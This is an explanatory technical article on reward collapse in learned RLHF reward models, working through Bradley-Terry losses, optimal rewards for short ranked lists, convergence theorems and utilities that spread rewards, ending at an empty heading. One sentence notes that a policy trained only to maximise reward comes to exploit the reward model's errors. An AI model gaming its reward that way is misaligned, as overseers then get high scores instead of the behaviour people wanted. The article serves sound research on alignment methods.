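# Reward collapse in learned reward models, and utility functions that preserve reward spread

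## How a reward model learns from rankings

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train the reward model on people's rankings of responses, and then train the language model to obtain high scores. If the reward model is trained for long enough, it can develop a fault called reward collapse, in which a response's score depends only on its rank. The best response then gets the same score whether the prompt was a factual question or a request for a story. Song, Cai and colleagues described and named the effect in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023), and proposed fixing it by choosing the training objective to suit the type of prompt.

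### Two models, one after the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. First, labellers compare several of its responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. In the second step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The labellers take no direct part in this step, so their judgements affect the policy only through the rewards.

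The standard reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, they took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number. They then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. They subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, because a policy trained only to maximize reward comes to exploit the reward model's errors.

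Reward collapse happens in the reward model, before any policy has trained on it. Three problems with similar names occur in the policy instead. Distribution collapse, a term Korbak (2024) uses in *Aligning language models with human preferences* when discussing plain reinforcement learning, is a loss of variety in what the policy writes. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for a policy that almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They attribute this to the drift penalty and expect it even with a perfect reward model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, use "reward collapse" itself for a different problem, in which length penalties lead reasoning models to shorten the long working they write before answering until their accuracy falls.

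### Why labellers rank

Labellers rank responses instead of scoring them because people struggle to put a number on a response and find it much easier to tell which of two is better, according to Song and colleagues. Rankings also avoid differences in calibration, since one labeller's seven out of ten may be another's five. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, argues that having people write example answers takes more labour than having them compare answers a machine has already produced. Ranking several responses at once also speeds up the collection of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, while a ranking of nine contains 36.

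A drawback of rankings is that they omit how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Response A ranks above response B whether A is slightly better phrased or B is gibberish. Even when annotators grade the strength of their preferences, the most common practice is to discard the grades and keep only which response they preferred, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

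The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers train the reward model to order pairs of responses, but then use it to score each response by itself and rely on those continuous scores to guide the policy. The training data give only the order of the responses, so the distances between their scores come from the loss function.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

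Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It assumes that each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, the probability becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

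This is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, evaluated at the reward difference. It is S-shaped and turns any number into a probability. The reward difference is thus the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers $i$ to $j$.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the weights that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For one comparison between a preferred response $w$ and a less preferred response $l$, this amounts to minimising the log-sigmoid loss

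$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2 to the preferred response and 1 to the other. The difference is 1, so the model's predicted probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. The loss would fall to about 0.13 if the preferred response received 3, and rise to about 1.31 if the two original rewards were swapped. Adding 100 to both original rewards gives 102 and 101, so the difference is still 1 and the loss doesn't change.

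Because labellers compare responses only within a prompt, the constant added to the rewards can differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss. A poem and a proof that both receive a reward of 2 are therefore not necessarily equally good. Before reinforcement learning starts, Ouyang and colleagues shift the rewards so that the labellers' own demonstrations have an average reward of zero. They apply the same shift to all prompts, so the gaps between responses stay the same. The reward model can learn only these gaps from the comparisons, and reward collapse appears in them.

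### From pairs to a ranked list

A ranked list of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which overlap heavily because each response appears in $n-1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them.

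Song and colleagues write the same objective with the sign reversed, as something to maximise. With the rewards ordered from the labeller's favourite, $r_1$, to the least liked response, $r_n$, each prompt contributes

$$S(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \sum_{1 \le i < j \le n} U(r_i - r_j),$$

where the utility $U$ is an increasing function of the reward difference. The usual choice is the log-sigmoid utility $U(z) = \log\big(1/(1+e^{-cz})\big)$ with a scale factor $c$. At $c = 1$ it is just the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign changed. Writing $U$ in place of the logarithm looks like mere bookkeeping, but it opens the door to other increasing functions, which also reward the right order and pay differently for large and small gaps.

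They also confine the rewards to the range from 0 to 1. This is an assumption of their analysis, since Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded. In a single ranking, the better response wins every comparison, and the log-sigmoid utility keeps rising, ever more slowly, as the gap between the two rewards widens. Without the bounds, the best gap would therefore be infinite. The bounds limit the gaps between adjacent responses to a total of at most 1.

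If three responses have rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, and $c = 1$, the pairwise differences are 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Their utilities are about −0.513, −0.437 and −0.313, which sum to about −1.264. Raising the middle reward would increase its difference from the lowest reward and reduce its difference from the highest.

### Closed-ended and open-ended prompts

Song and colleagues illustrate their complaint with two prompts. One asks for the capital city of New Zealand and is closed-ended, meaning that a response is right or wrong. The other asks for a short story about the user's best friend and is open-ended, meaning that it has many possible responses of varying quality. In their view, the two prompts should have different reward distributions over the range from 0 to 1. Rewards for answers about New Zealand should be polarised, close to 0 or 1, while rewards for stories should be spread continuously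 over the range. Some prompts mix the two types, such as one that asks for the capital and then for some interesting stories about it.

This is a claim about what rewards ought to look like, and they support it mainly by describing how rewards would affect the policy. Clear-cut rewards would push the policy towards the correct answer, while graded ones would let it give diverse responses. They also suspect, but did not test, that GPT-4 is poorly calibrated after RLHF partly because the reward model does not account for this difference.

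The Bradley-Terry model gives the claim some support. Suppose a hundred labellers judged every pair. If 99 of them preferred "Wellington" to "Auckland", the fitted gap would be $\log 99$, or about 4.6, while two equally good correct answers would split the votes and have no gap. The rewards would form two clusters. Two stories might divide the labellers 60 to 40, for a gap of 0.4, or 75 to 25, for a gap of 1.1, so the rewards for a set of stories would spread out. But when a reward model is trained on one ranking per prompt, each pair gets only one vote, and every preference is recorded as unanimous. A second labeller would often have voted differently, since Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

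The claim is weaker on another point, because the type of prompt does not determine how good the responses in a particular list are. A capable language model may name Wellington in all of its answers, and a list of eight stories may contain seven dull ones and one very good one. "High or low" and "evenly spread" at best describe a typical list.

Both types of prompt appear in the same training data. In Ouyang and colleagues' dataset, about 57% of prompts were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering.

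Since then, automatic checks have replaced reward models for some closed-ended prompts. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Lee and colleagues start from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then add terms for length and format. Such rewards are polarised by construction. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes this kind of training as a separate stage for domains where answers can be verified. He places RLHF, which still uses learned reward models, in the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers use a general language model as a judge instead, but Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower on tests of reward models than models trained for the purpose. A learned reward model today therefore probably handles a larger share of open-ended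 prompts than InstructGPT's did, although ordinary conversation still includes plenty of factual questions that cannot be checked automatically.

### The late phase of training

Reward collapse happens near the end of training, when the network approaches interpolation, meaning that it reaches the optimum of its objective on every training example. A reward model can put every list in the right order without reaching this optimum. For example, the rewards 1, 0.6 and 0 order three responses correctly, but the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 give a slightly higher sum, −1.261 compared with −1.264. If training continues after the order is right, it will keep moving the middle response's reward, although the labeller never said where between the other two that response belongs.

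Interest in this late phase of training comes from work on classifiers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of the examples in each class converge towards a single point if training continues after the network has classified all its training examples correctly. In reward models, the reward distributions of different prompts converge towards each other because the prompt does not appear in the sum $S$.

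It is less clear how close ordinary reward models come to interpolation. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, whereas Song and colleagues made ten passes over 128 prompts to show the collapse in a language model.

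## Why one loss gives every prompt the same rewards

Suppose that a reward model does reach the optimum on every training example. Training then maximises the sum of $S$ over all the prompts $x$ in the dataset,

$$\sum_x S\big(r_1(x),\dots,r_n(x)\big),$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the reward of the response that the labeller placed $i$-th for prompt $x$.

The network uses the prompt and the response to compute $r_i(x)$, but the prompt has no other effect on the objective, because $U$ depends only on the difference between two rewards. If the network has enough capacity to output any reward for any response, each prompt's rewards can be chosen independently, so the total is largest when each prompt's term is as large as possible. For every prompt, this means finding the $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 that maximise the same function $S$. If this problem has only one solution, $(r_1^*,\dots,r_n^*)$, every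 prompt gets those rewards. Song and colleagues therefore blame the collapse mainly on an objective that doesn't use information about the prompt.

At that point a response's reward depends only on its rank and the number of responses in the list, not on how much better or worse it is than the others. Ouyang and colleagues' lists had between four and nine responses, so a fully collapsed reward model trained on them would have six reward distributions, one for each length.

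The labels can't prevent this, because a ranking of four answers about New Zealand and a ranking of four stories have the same label: first, second, third and fourth. Any difference between the two lists' rewards must come from the network. The network tends to give similar rewards to similar texts, so partway through training, two almost identical correct answers may well have almost identical rewards. At interpolation this tendency no longer affects the training lists, since each reward has moved to the value that maximises $S$.

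The argument no longer holds if each prompt $x$ has its own utility $U_x$, as in the prompt-aware approach, because each prompt then has a different optimization problem. The effect of this change depends on how much the solution varies with $U$, which we can calculate by hand for short lists.

### Four responses

Take four responses and any increasing $U$. Raising $r_1$ widens every gap below the top response, and lowering $r_4$ widens every gap above the bottom one, so the best choice is always $r_1 = 1$ and $r_4 = 0$. Only the two middle rewards remain open:

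$$S = U(1) + U(1-r_2) + U(r_2) + U(1-r_3) + U(r_3) + U(r_2-r_3).$$

Raising $r_2$ widens the runner-up's gaps to the two responses below it and narrows its gap to the one above. If $U'$ is the slope of $U$, which measures how much a pair's utility grows when its gap widens a little, the net effect is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_2} = U'(r_2) + U'(r_2-r_3) - U'(1-r_2).$$

The simplest utility is $U(z) = z$, whose slope is 1 everywhere. The net effect of raising $r_2$ is then $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ whatever the rewards are, so $r_2$ rises to its upper bound of 1. The third response has two responses above it and one below, so $r_3$ falls to 0. The optimum is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, with a sum of 4, whereas evenly spaced rewards would give about 3.33. The top two responses therefore get the same reward, even though the labeller ranked one above the other.

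The log-sigmoid utility has the slope $U'(z) = c/(1+e^{cz})$, which falls as the gap widens, so a pair that is far apart adds less to the net effect than a pair that is close together. With $c = 1$, the slope doesn't fall enough to separate the top two rewards. At $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ it is 0.27 for each of the runner-up's two gaps of 1, or 0.54 together, and 0.50 for its zero gap to the top response. Lowering $r_2$ would therefore reduce $S$ slightly more through the two wide gaps than it would increase $S$ through the zero gap. Because $S$ is concave (it never curves upwards), a point that no small change improves is the best point overall. The optimum is again $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, with a sum of −2.639 against −2.763 for even spacing.

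With $c = 4$, lowering $r_2$ from $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ instead raises the sum, because the wide gaps contribute only 0.07 each, against 2 for the tied pair. The sum stops rising at $r_2 \approx 0.70$, where the contributions of 0.23 and 0.69 from the two lower responses balance the 0.92 from the top response. Symmetry then puts $r_3$ at about 0.30, because replacing every reward by 1 minus itself and reversing the order preserves all the gaps, so a unique optimum must stay the same. Song and colleagues prove this symmetry as a lemma, along with the fact that the optimal rewards follow the ranking.

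The same calculation gives these optima for other scale factors and for lists of five:

| Scale factor $c$ | Optimal rewards, four responses | Optimal rewards, five responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.50, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 1, 1, 0.50, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 1, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0 |

With the same formula and rankings, changing the scale factor $c$ moves the rewards from fully polarised to almost evenly spread. In lists of four, the top two responses stay tied until $2/(1+e^c)$ drops below one half, at $c = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, just above the ordinary value of 1. In lists of five, they stay tied until $c$ is about 2.02.

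Under the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1, the widest possible gap corresponds to a win probability of $\sigma(c)$. At $c = 1$ this is 73%, so the reward model can't be nearly certain about any pair. It does best by using its whole range to separate the top half of the list from the bottom half, even if the top two responses then get the same reward. At $c = 4$ the widest gap corresponds to 98%. Widening an already large gap then adds little, so the model gains more by separating neighbours.

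No single row suits both of Song and colleagues' example prompts. At $c = 1$, the top two responses get 1 and the other two get 0. These rewards are right for the New Zealand prompt if two of the four answers are correct, but if three are correct, one of them gets 0. Two of the four stories also get 1 and the other two get 0, however close in quality they are. At $c = 4$, the stories get plausibly graded rewards, but if two of the New Zealand answers are correct, the second gets 0.70 and the wrong answer in third place gets 0.30.

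The bounds on the rewards matter as much as the scale factor $c$, because the log-sigmoid utility depends only on the product of $c$ and the reward gap. Rewards between 0 and 4 with $c = 1$ therefore have the same relative optimum as rewards between 0 and 1 with $c = 4$. An ordinary reward model has no such bounds. If its rewards were always optimal for the range they had reached, then as that range grew, the rewards for four responses, rescaled to between 0 and 1, would move from $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ towards equal spacing. All prompts would still share one distribution, but it would be more even. The polarised optimum at $c = 1$ is therefore partly a result of the limits that Song and colleagues place on the rewards, while the sameness across prompts doesn't depend on where those limits are set.

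### Two and three responses

With two responses, the only term is $U(r_1 - r_2)$. Every increasing utility is largest when the gap is as wide as possible, so the optimum is always $(1, 0)$, including for linear and log-sigmoid utilities with any scale factor.

With three responses, the top and bottom rewards are again 1 and 0, and the middle reward $r_2$ maximises $U(1-r_2) + U(r_2)$. The two gaps add up to 1. If the utility is strictly concave, meaning its slope falls as the gap widens, the sum is largest when the gaps are equal, because shifting a little width from the wider gap to the narrower one increases the sum. Every strictly concave utility therefore gives $(1, 0.5, 0)$. Other utilities can give different results. Under $U(z) = z$, the middle reward cancels out of the sum and can take any value. Under $U(z) = z^2$, whose slope rises, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ are both optimal.

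Four responses is thus the shortest list for which two strictly concave utilities can have different optima. It follows from the calculation above, though Song and colleagues do not report it, that a prompt-aware utility cannot change the optimum if a dataset has only one pair of responses per prompt. The preferred response gets 1 and the other gets 0 under any such utility. A steeper utility may widen the gap faster, so the choice can still affect a model that has not finished training.

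Song and colleagues note that preference data usually contain a single pair of responses per prompt. For such data, the collapse is complete in that two stories of almost equal quality receive rewards as far apart as those for "Wellington" and "Auckland". The remedy would require longer lists of ranked responses, such as those Ouyang and colleagues collected.

### Near the optimum

A network never reaches the exact optimum, so it matters whether the collapse also appears when training merely comes close. Theorem 1 in the October 2025 version of the paper by Song and colleagues addresses this. It assumes a strongly concave utility, a complete and noise-free ranking for each prompt, and a network with enough capacity to fit them all. If the objective, summed over the whole dataset, falls only slightly short of its maximum, then every prompt's rewards lie close to the same list $r^*$, up to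 a constant $c(x)$ that may differ between prompts. (This constant has nothing to do with the scale factor $c$.)

Strong concavity means that the utility curves downwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. More exactly, there is a number $\mu > 0$ such that $U$ lies below each of its tangent lines by at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance from the point of contact. The log-sigmoid utility with $c = 1$ satisfies this with $\mu \approx 0.197$ when all rewards are between 0 and 1. It would not be strongly concave if rewards were unbounded, because the curve becomes nearly straight at large reward gaps. The linear utility is not strongly concave on any range of rewards.

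A short calculation shows why this condition is useful and where $c(x)$ comes from. Apply the tangent-line property to each pair, with the tangent drawn at the pair's optimal gap $r_i^* - r_j^*$. The straight-line parts of these comparisons can't add up to an improvement, because $r^*$ is already the best list in the allowed range. What remains is a lower bound on the shortfall of one prompt:

$$S(r^*) - S(r) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i<j}\big[(r_i-r_j)-(r_i^*-r_j^*)\big]^2 \;=\; \frac{\mu n}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i-r_i^*-c(x)\big)^2,$$

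where $c(x)$ is the average of $r_i - r_i^*$ over the list. The constant has to appear because comparisons within a prompt never fix the overall level of its rewards. Near the optimum the shift must be small anyway, since the rewards already fill almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

We can check the bound on the three responses with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0. Their optimum is $(1, 0.5, 0)$, and at $c = 1$ their sum is about 0.0023 below the maximum. The right-hand side of the bound is about 0.0020. The objective is also very flat near its maximum in this example, since misplacing the middle response by a tenth of the range barely lowers it.

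That flatness makes the theorem's condition strict. The condition limits the total shortfall over all prompts. For lists of four with $c = 1$, if the total shortfall is 0.01, the bound guarantees that no reward differs from the common list by more than about 0.16 after the shift. That total allows an average shortfall of about 0.00008 per prompt in a dataset of 128 prompts, and about 0.0000003 in one the size of InstructGPT's, which has some 33,000 prompts.

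Averaging the same inequality over the prompts shows that if the shortfall averages 0.001 per prompt, the root-mean-square deviation of the rewards from the common list is at most about 0.025. A few prompts could be exceptions, but most of the dataset would have collapsed. The theorem needs its stricter condition because it covers every prompt. Collapse in the ordinary sense, where nearly all prompts have similar rewards, could happen well before training meets that condition.

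The assumption of complete rankings affects which list the rewards converge to. Suppose the labeller ranks four responses but developers train only on neighbouring pairs. The objective then has one term for each of the three gaps between neighbours. The gaps add up to 1, and every strictly concave utility makes them equal. The optimum is therefore $(1, 0.67, 0.33, 0)$, even at $c = 1$, where training on all six pairs gives $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. If developers used the same selection of pairs for every prompt, the rewards would still collapse, but to a different list. If the selection varied from prompt to prompt, the reward distributions would vary too, but the variation would be unrelated to whether a prompt is open-ended.

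The assumption of noise-free rankings is a bigger reason that the objective contains no information about the prompt. If two labellers disagree about a pair with reward gap $z$, the pair contributes $U(z) + U(-z)$, which is largest at $z = 0$ when the utility is strictly concave. Two stories that the labellers disagree about would then get the same reward, while "Wellington" and "Auckland", which they rank the same way, would stay a full unit apart.

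The remaining assumption, sufficient capacity, concerns only the training lists. The theorem doesn't determine the rewards for responses the model has never seen, such as those the policy produces during reinforcement learning. Whether a collapsed reward model gives the same reward distribution on new prompts depends on how it generalises, which only an experiment can show.

### The StackExchange experiment

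The first version of the paper, from May 2023, named the effect, traced it to the objective, and derived the limiting reward distributions for several utilities as lists grow long. It also proposed the prompt-aware utility and tested it with response length as the known reward. The authors presented the work that year at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, under the longer title *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models: A Prompt-Aware Approach to Preference Rankings*. The October 2025 version added Theorem 1 and an experiment on real questions and answers. Some of the new material may be older, because the abstract of the workshop paper already has the wording of the later version.

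For the added experiment, Song and colleagues took 128 prompts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with five responses to each. Their reward model was GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used all ten pairs from each ranking, for a total of 1,280 comparisons. They trained the model for ten epochs, or full passes over the data, with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

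These conditions are close to the ones in the theorem. The rankings are complete, and the network has about a million parameters for every comparison, so it probably has enough capacity to reach the optimum. The repeated passes give it time to get close. The resulting figure shows the reward distributions of different prompts converging to nearly the same one late in training. The derivation assumes that each reward can be set independently, whereas a real network computes all of them with the same weights. The convergence is evidence that sharing weights doesn't prevent the collapse, at least for a small dataset and a long training run.

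The figure is weaker evidence that the collapse erases a distinction worth keeping. Song and colleagues didn't sort the 128 prompts into closed-ended and open-ended ones, so the figure can't show that a factual question and a request for a story end up with the same rewards. If most of the prompts were of one type, similar distributions would be roughly what they recommend. Their experiment with response length does separate the two types, but it replaces human judgement with an artificial reward.

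They also didn't train a policy on the StackExchange reward model. So the experiment doesn't show whether collapsed rewards would make a policy's responses worse or less varied, or whether the policy would learn much the same from any rewards that rank responses correctly.

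## Which utility gives which reward distribution

Song and colleagues change only the utility, leaving the rankings and the network alone. They use $U(z) = z$ for closed-ended prompts, $U(z) = -1/z$ for open-ended prompts, and the log-sigmoid utility for prompts that mix the two types. The optimal reward distribution can then differ between prompt types.

Choosing the utility function by prompt type replaces one common reward distribution with three, but the distribution still can't differ between prompts of the same type. Two requests for stories have the same utility function, so their rewards still collapse to the same list, even if the first set of stories is much more uneven in quality than the second.

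Song and colleagues take their utilities from three broader classes. The first contains the powers $z^g$ with $0 < g < 1$, and $U(z) = z$ is the limiting case $g = 1$. The second contains $-z^{-g}$ with $0 < g \le 1$, together with $\log z$, which replaces the $g = 0$ case. (The October 2025 version of their paper misprints the formula for this class, but the formula in the May 2023 version is correct.) The third contains the log-sigmoid utility with different scale factors $c$.

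The first two classes form a single family. Multiplying a utility by a positive constant doesn't move its optimum, and up to such a constant every member has the slope

$$U'(z) = z^{-(1+s)},$$

with $s = -g$ in the first class and $s = g$ in the second. At $s = -1$ the slope is constant, which gives $U(z) = z$. At $s = 0$ it is $1/z$, the slope of $\log z$, and at $s = 1$ it is $1/z^2$, the slope of $-1/z$.

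### How the slope places the rewards

In a longer list, every response's reward is set the same way as the runner-up's in the list of four. Each lower-ranked response pushes the reward up with a strength equal to the utility function's slope at the gap between the two rewards, and each higher-ranked response pushes it down by the same rule. The reward settles where the pushes balance, or at an end of the range if they never do.

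Under $U(z) = z$, every push has strength 1, regardless of the gap between the two rewards. The net push on response $i$ in a list of $n$ is the number of responses below it minus the number above it, or $n + 1 - 2i$. The upper half of the list therefore ends at 1 and the lower half at 0. If $n$ is odd, the middle response has zero net push and can take any reward.

A slope that is steep near zero prevents these ties. Under $-1/z$, the slope is 10,000 at a gap of 0.01 and 1 at a gap of 1, so close neighbours push each other apart far more strongly than distant responses do. Two tied responses would make the sum minus infinity. Under $\log z$, the slope at a gap of 0.01 is 100, which still prevents ties but gives distant responses more influence.

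The four-response example shows the difference. As before, $r_1 = 1$ and $r_4 = 0$, and symmetry gives $r_3 = 1 - r_2$. Under $\log z$ the pushes on the runner-up balance when

$$\frac{1}{r_2} + \frac{1}{2r_2 - 1} = \frac{1}{1 - r_2},$$

which gives $r_2 = (1 + 1/\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.72$ and the optimum $(1, 0.72, 0.28, 0)$. Under $-1/z$ each term is squared. The solution is then $r_2 \approx 0.68$, where pushes of 2.16 and 7.65 from below balance 9.81 from above, and the optimum is $(1, 0.68, 0.32, 0)$. Even spacing would put the runner-up at 0.67.

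The formula $-1/z$ is usable only for positive gaps, but an untrained reward model orders many pairs wrongly, which makes their gaps negative. At $z = -0.1$, the formula gives a utility of $+10$, higher than any correctly ordered pair can achieve. In practice, a developer therefore has to use some other increasing function for gaps at or below zero. The theory doesn't need this change because the rewards follow the ranking at the optimum, so every gap is positive.

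### The limits for long lists

Song and colleagues derive the reward distributions that these utilities approach as lists grow long. The answers are Beta distributions, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. The symmetric ones, Beta$(a, a)$, have a density proportional to

$$[r(1-r)]^{a-1}.$$

When $a$ is less than 1, the density is U-shaped, with most rewards near the two ends. The rewards concentrate more at the ends as $a$ approaches 0. At $a = 1$, the distribution is uniform.

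By Theorem 2 in the 2025 version, the rewards for the first class tend to Beta$\big(\tfrac{1-g}{2}, \tfrac{1-g}{2}\big)$. As $g$ approaches 1, half the rewards go to 0 and half go to 1. By Theorem 3, the rewards for the second class tend to Beta$\big(\tfrac{1+g}{2}, \tfrac{1+g}{2}\big)$. For $\log z$ that is Beta$(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is still U-shaped, and for $-1/z$ it is the uniform distribution. In terms of $s$, both results are Beta$\big(\tfrac{1+s}{2}, \tfrac{1+s}{2}\big)$.

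The proof looks at a single reward among very many. Put it at position $t$ and let $X$ be another reward drawn at random from the list. The average utility of the gap between them is

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}\,U(|X - t|).$$

If $f$ were higher at 0.9 than at 0.6, moving a few rewards from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the total. So at the optimum, $f$ must have the same value wherever there are rewards. For the utilities with $s$ between $-1$ and 1, only one distribution satisfies this condition over the whole range, so we only need to find a candidate and check it.

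The linear utility is easy to check. With half the rewards at 0 and half at 1, the average gap from $t$ is $\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12(1-t) = \tfrac12$ for every $t$. For $\log z$, if the rewards were uniformly distributed, a reward at either end would have an average utility of $-1$ and one in the middle would have about $-1.69$. Rewards would therefore move outwards until the density became Beta$(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, under which every position has the same average utility, $-\log 4$ or about $-1.39$.

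### Charges on a line

Physicists and mathematicians solved this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. If the rewards are the positions of $n$ equal electric charges on a straight wire, maximising the sum of $-1/z$ over all pairs minimises the total energy, because two charges at distance $z$ have energy $1/z$ in suitable units. The charges repel one another with a force proportional to $1/z^2$, which is the slope of $-1/z$. The other values of $s$ correspond to forces that fall more slowly with distance.

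Chafaï, Saff and Womersley (2021), in *On the solution of a Riesz equilibrium problem and integral identities*, present Marcel Riesz's general formula for the least-energy distribution of charge inside a ball, which covers both power-law and logarithmic repulsion. The potential, which corresponds to $f$ with the sign reversed, is constant throughout the ball. They state the theorem for two or more dimensions and credit Pólya and Szegő with the earlier cases, including the one-dimensional one. In one dimension, the ball is an interval and Riesz's formula gives the Beta density above.

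The same theorem explains why the linear utility is different. When the repulsion weakens slowly enough with distance, all the charge moves to the surface of the ball. In one dimension, the ball is an interval and its surface is the two endpoints. The charge moves to these endpoints exactly at $s = -1$, where the force no longer weakens with distance.

Riesz's formula does not cover $-1/z$, because in one dimension it requires $s < 1$, and at $s = 1$ any continuous distribution has infinite energy. The uniform limit has to come from placing a finite number of charges and letting the number grow. Amore and Jacobo (2018), in *Thomson problem in one dimension*, trace the question back to one of Maxwell's last papers. They computed the best positions on a straight wire for every number of charges from 2 to 200, and for 500, 1,000 and 2,000. As the number grew, the gaps between neighbours steadily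 but slowly became more equal. Even with 2,000 charges, they were still sparser in the middle of the wire than near its ends.

Ranked lists are short in practice, so $-1/z$ spaces the rewards only approximately evenly. In a list of four, the gaps between consecutive rewards are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. In a list of five, the optimal rewards are about $(1, 0.77, 0.50, 0.23, 0)$, whereas even spacing would put the second response at 0.75. These deviations are small compared with the labelling noise that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

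The utility $\log z$ also has exact solutions for short lists. *Generalized Thomson problem in arbitrary dimensions and non-euclidean geometries* (2013) describes a connection between charges on a line and orthogonal polynomials, a family that includes Legendre's. The inner rewards under $\log z$ are the points where the slope of a Legendre polynomial is zero, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. The $\sqrt5$ in the four-response solution comes from these points.

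### How many rewards the log-sigmoid leaves at the ends

The log-sigmoid utility has a finite slope at zero, $c/2$, so it can leave responses tied. Song and colleagues' Theorem 4 puts a lower limit on the share of rewards at exactly 0 and exactly 1 in long lists. It applies to any increasing, concave utility whose slope is finite at a gap of 0 and still positive at a gap of 1. The share at each end is at least

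$$\frac{U'(1)}{U'(0) + U'(1)}.$$

To derive this, suppose a fraction $q$ of the list ranks above a given response. Raising that response's reward narrows its gaps to the responses above and widens its gaps to those below. Because the slope of $U$ falls as the gap widens, the narrower gaps lower the sum at a rate of at most $q\,U'(0)$, and the wider gaps raise it at a rate of at least $(1-q)\,U'(1)$, with both rates divided by the number of responses in the list. As long as the second quantity is larger, raising the reward always increases the sum, so the reward goes to 1. This holds for every $q$ below the fraction in the formula.

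With $c = 1$, the two slopes are 0.5 and about 0.269, and the bound is 35% at each end. With $c = 4$, they are 2 and about 0.072, and the bound falls to 3.5%. For $U(z) = z$, the slopes are equal and the bound is 50%, which is the exact answer.

The bound is close to the true value at $c = 1$ and far from it at $c = 4$. Solving the condition that $f$ is constant gives about 38% of the rewards at each end for $c = 1$, with the remaining 23% spread almost evenly between the ends. For $c = 4$, it gives about 20% at each end and 59% in between. The 3.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how strongly log-sigmoid$(4z)$ polarises long lists, since about 40% of responses end up at exactly 0 or 1.

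Theorem 5 characterises the full reward distribution for strongly concave, increasing utilities that stay finite at a gap of zero, such as the log-sigmoid, although there is no simple formula for it. As the list grows, the rewards converge to the unique distribution on the range that maximises the expected utility of the gap between two independently drawn rewards. This distribution is symmetric about one half.

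The next table compares the utilities. Only the column for four responses describes lists of a realistic length. The last column gives the share of rewards in a long list that lie within 0.1 of either end of the reward range.

| Utility | Optimal rewards, four responses | Limit for long lists | Variance of the limit | Near an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
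| log-sigmoid, $c = 1$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 38% at each end | 0.21 | 81% |
| $\sqrt{z}$ | 1, 0.82, 0.18, 0 | Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 0.17 | 62% |
| log-sigmoid, $c = 4$ | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 20% at each end | 0.15 | 51% |
| $\log z$ | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.125 | 41% |
| $-1/z$ | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | uniform | 0.083 | 20% |

The utilities differ much less in short lists than in the limit, because the top and bottom rewards are always at the ends, and in a list of four that is half the rewards. In lists of four and five, the log-sigmoid with $c = 10$ is slightly closer to equal spacing than $-1/z$. For lists of the length that labellers rank, a developer could therefore get most of the effect by keeping the log-sigmoid and choosing only the scale factor by prompt type. This would also avoid the problem with negative gaps, since the log-sigmoid increases over all gaps, including negative ones.

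### Even coverage and variance

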